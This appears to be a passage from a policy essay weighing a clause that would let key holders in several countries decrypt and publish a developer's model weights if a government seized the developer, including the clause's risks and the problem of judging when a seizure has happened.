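A government can control a developer's models without owning the developer. In 2026 the US government temporarily imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards, Fortune reported. The government also initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, describes the action against Anthropic as Washington switching off the company's most powerful model.

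These measures restricted who could use the models. A government that seized a developer outright, to use its models for surveillance or to stay in power, would be much harder to stop. It could prohibit the release, take the custodian's copy and arrest the board. The threat of lost profits would hardly deter it. It might care more about others gaining use of the model, particularly other states, but it would still have the data centres.

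Key holders in different countries would be harder for a government to stop. If any three of five key holders could decrypt the model and no government could stop more than two of them, the others could still decrypt and publish a copy stored abroad. But they might be breaking the law in their own countries, and the government of the country where the copy was stored might take the model for itself instead.

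Publication could also help authoritarian governments. Amodei's main fear is that they will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or repression. If the seized model was ahead of theirs, publication would let them use it, and they have more computing power than most of the citizens the clause was supposed to protect.

The key holders would first have to decide whether a seizure had taken place. A government might take charge of a developer for a few weeks after a serious theft, with the approval of its courts, and key holders abroad would have to judge its motives from news reports. Careful key holders would wait for better information. If they waited three months, their copy might be no better than the models anyone could already download.
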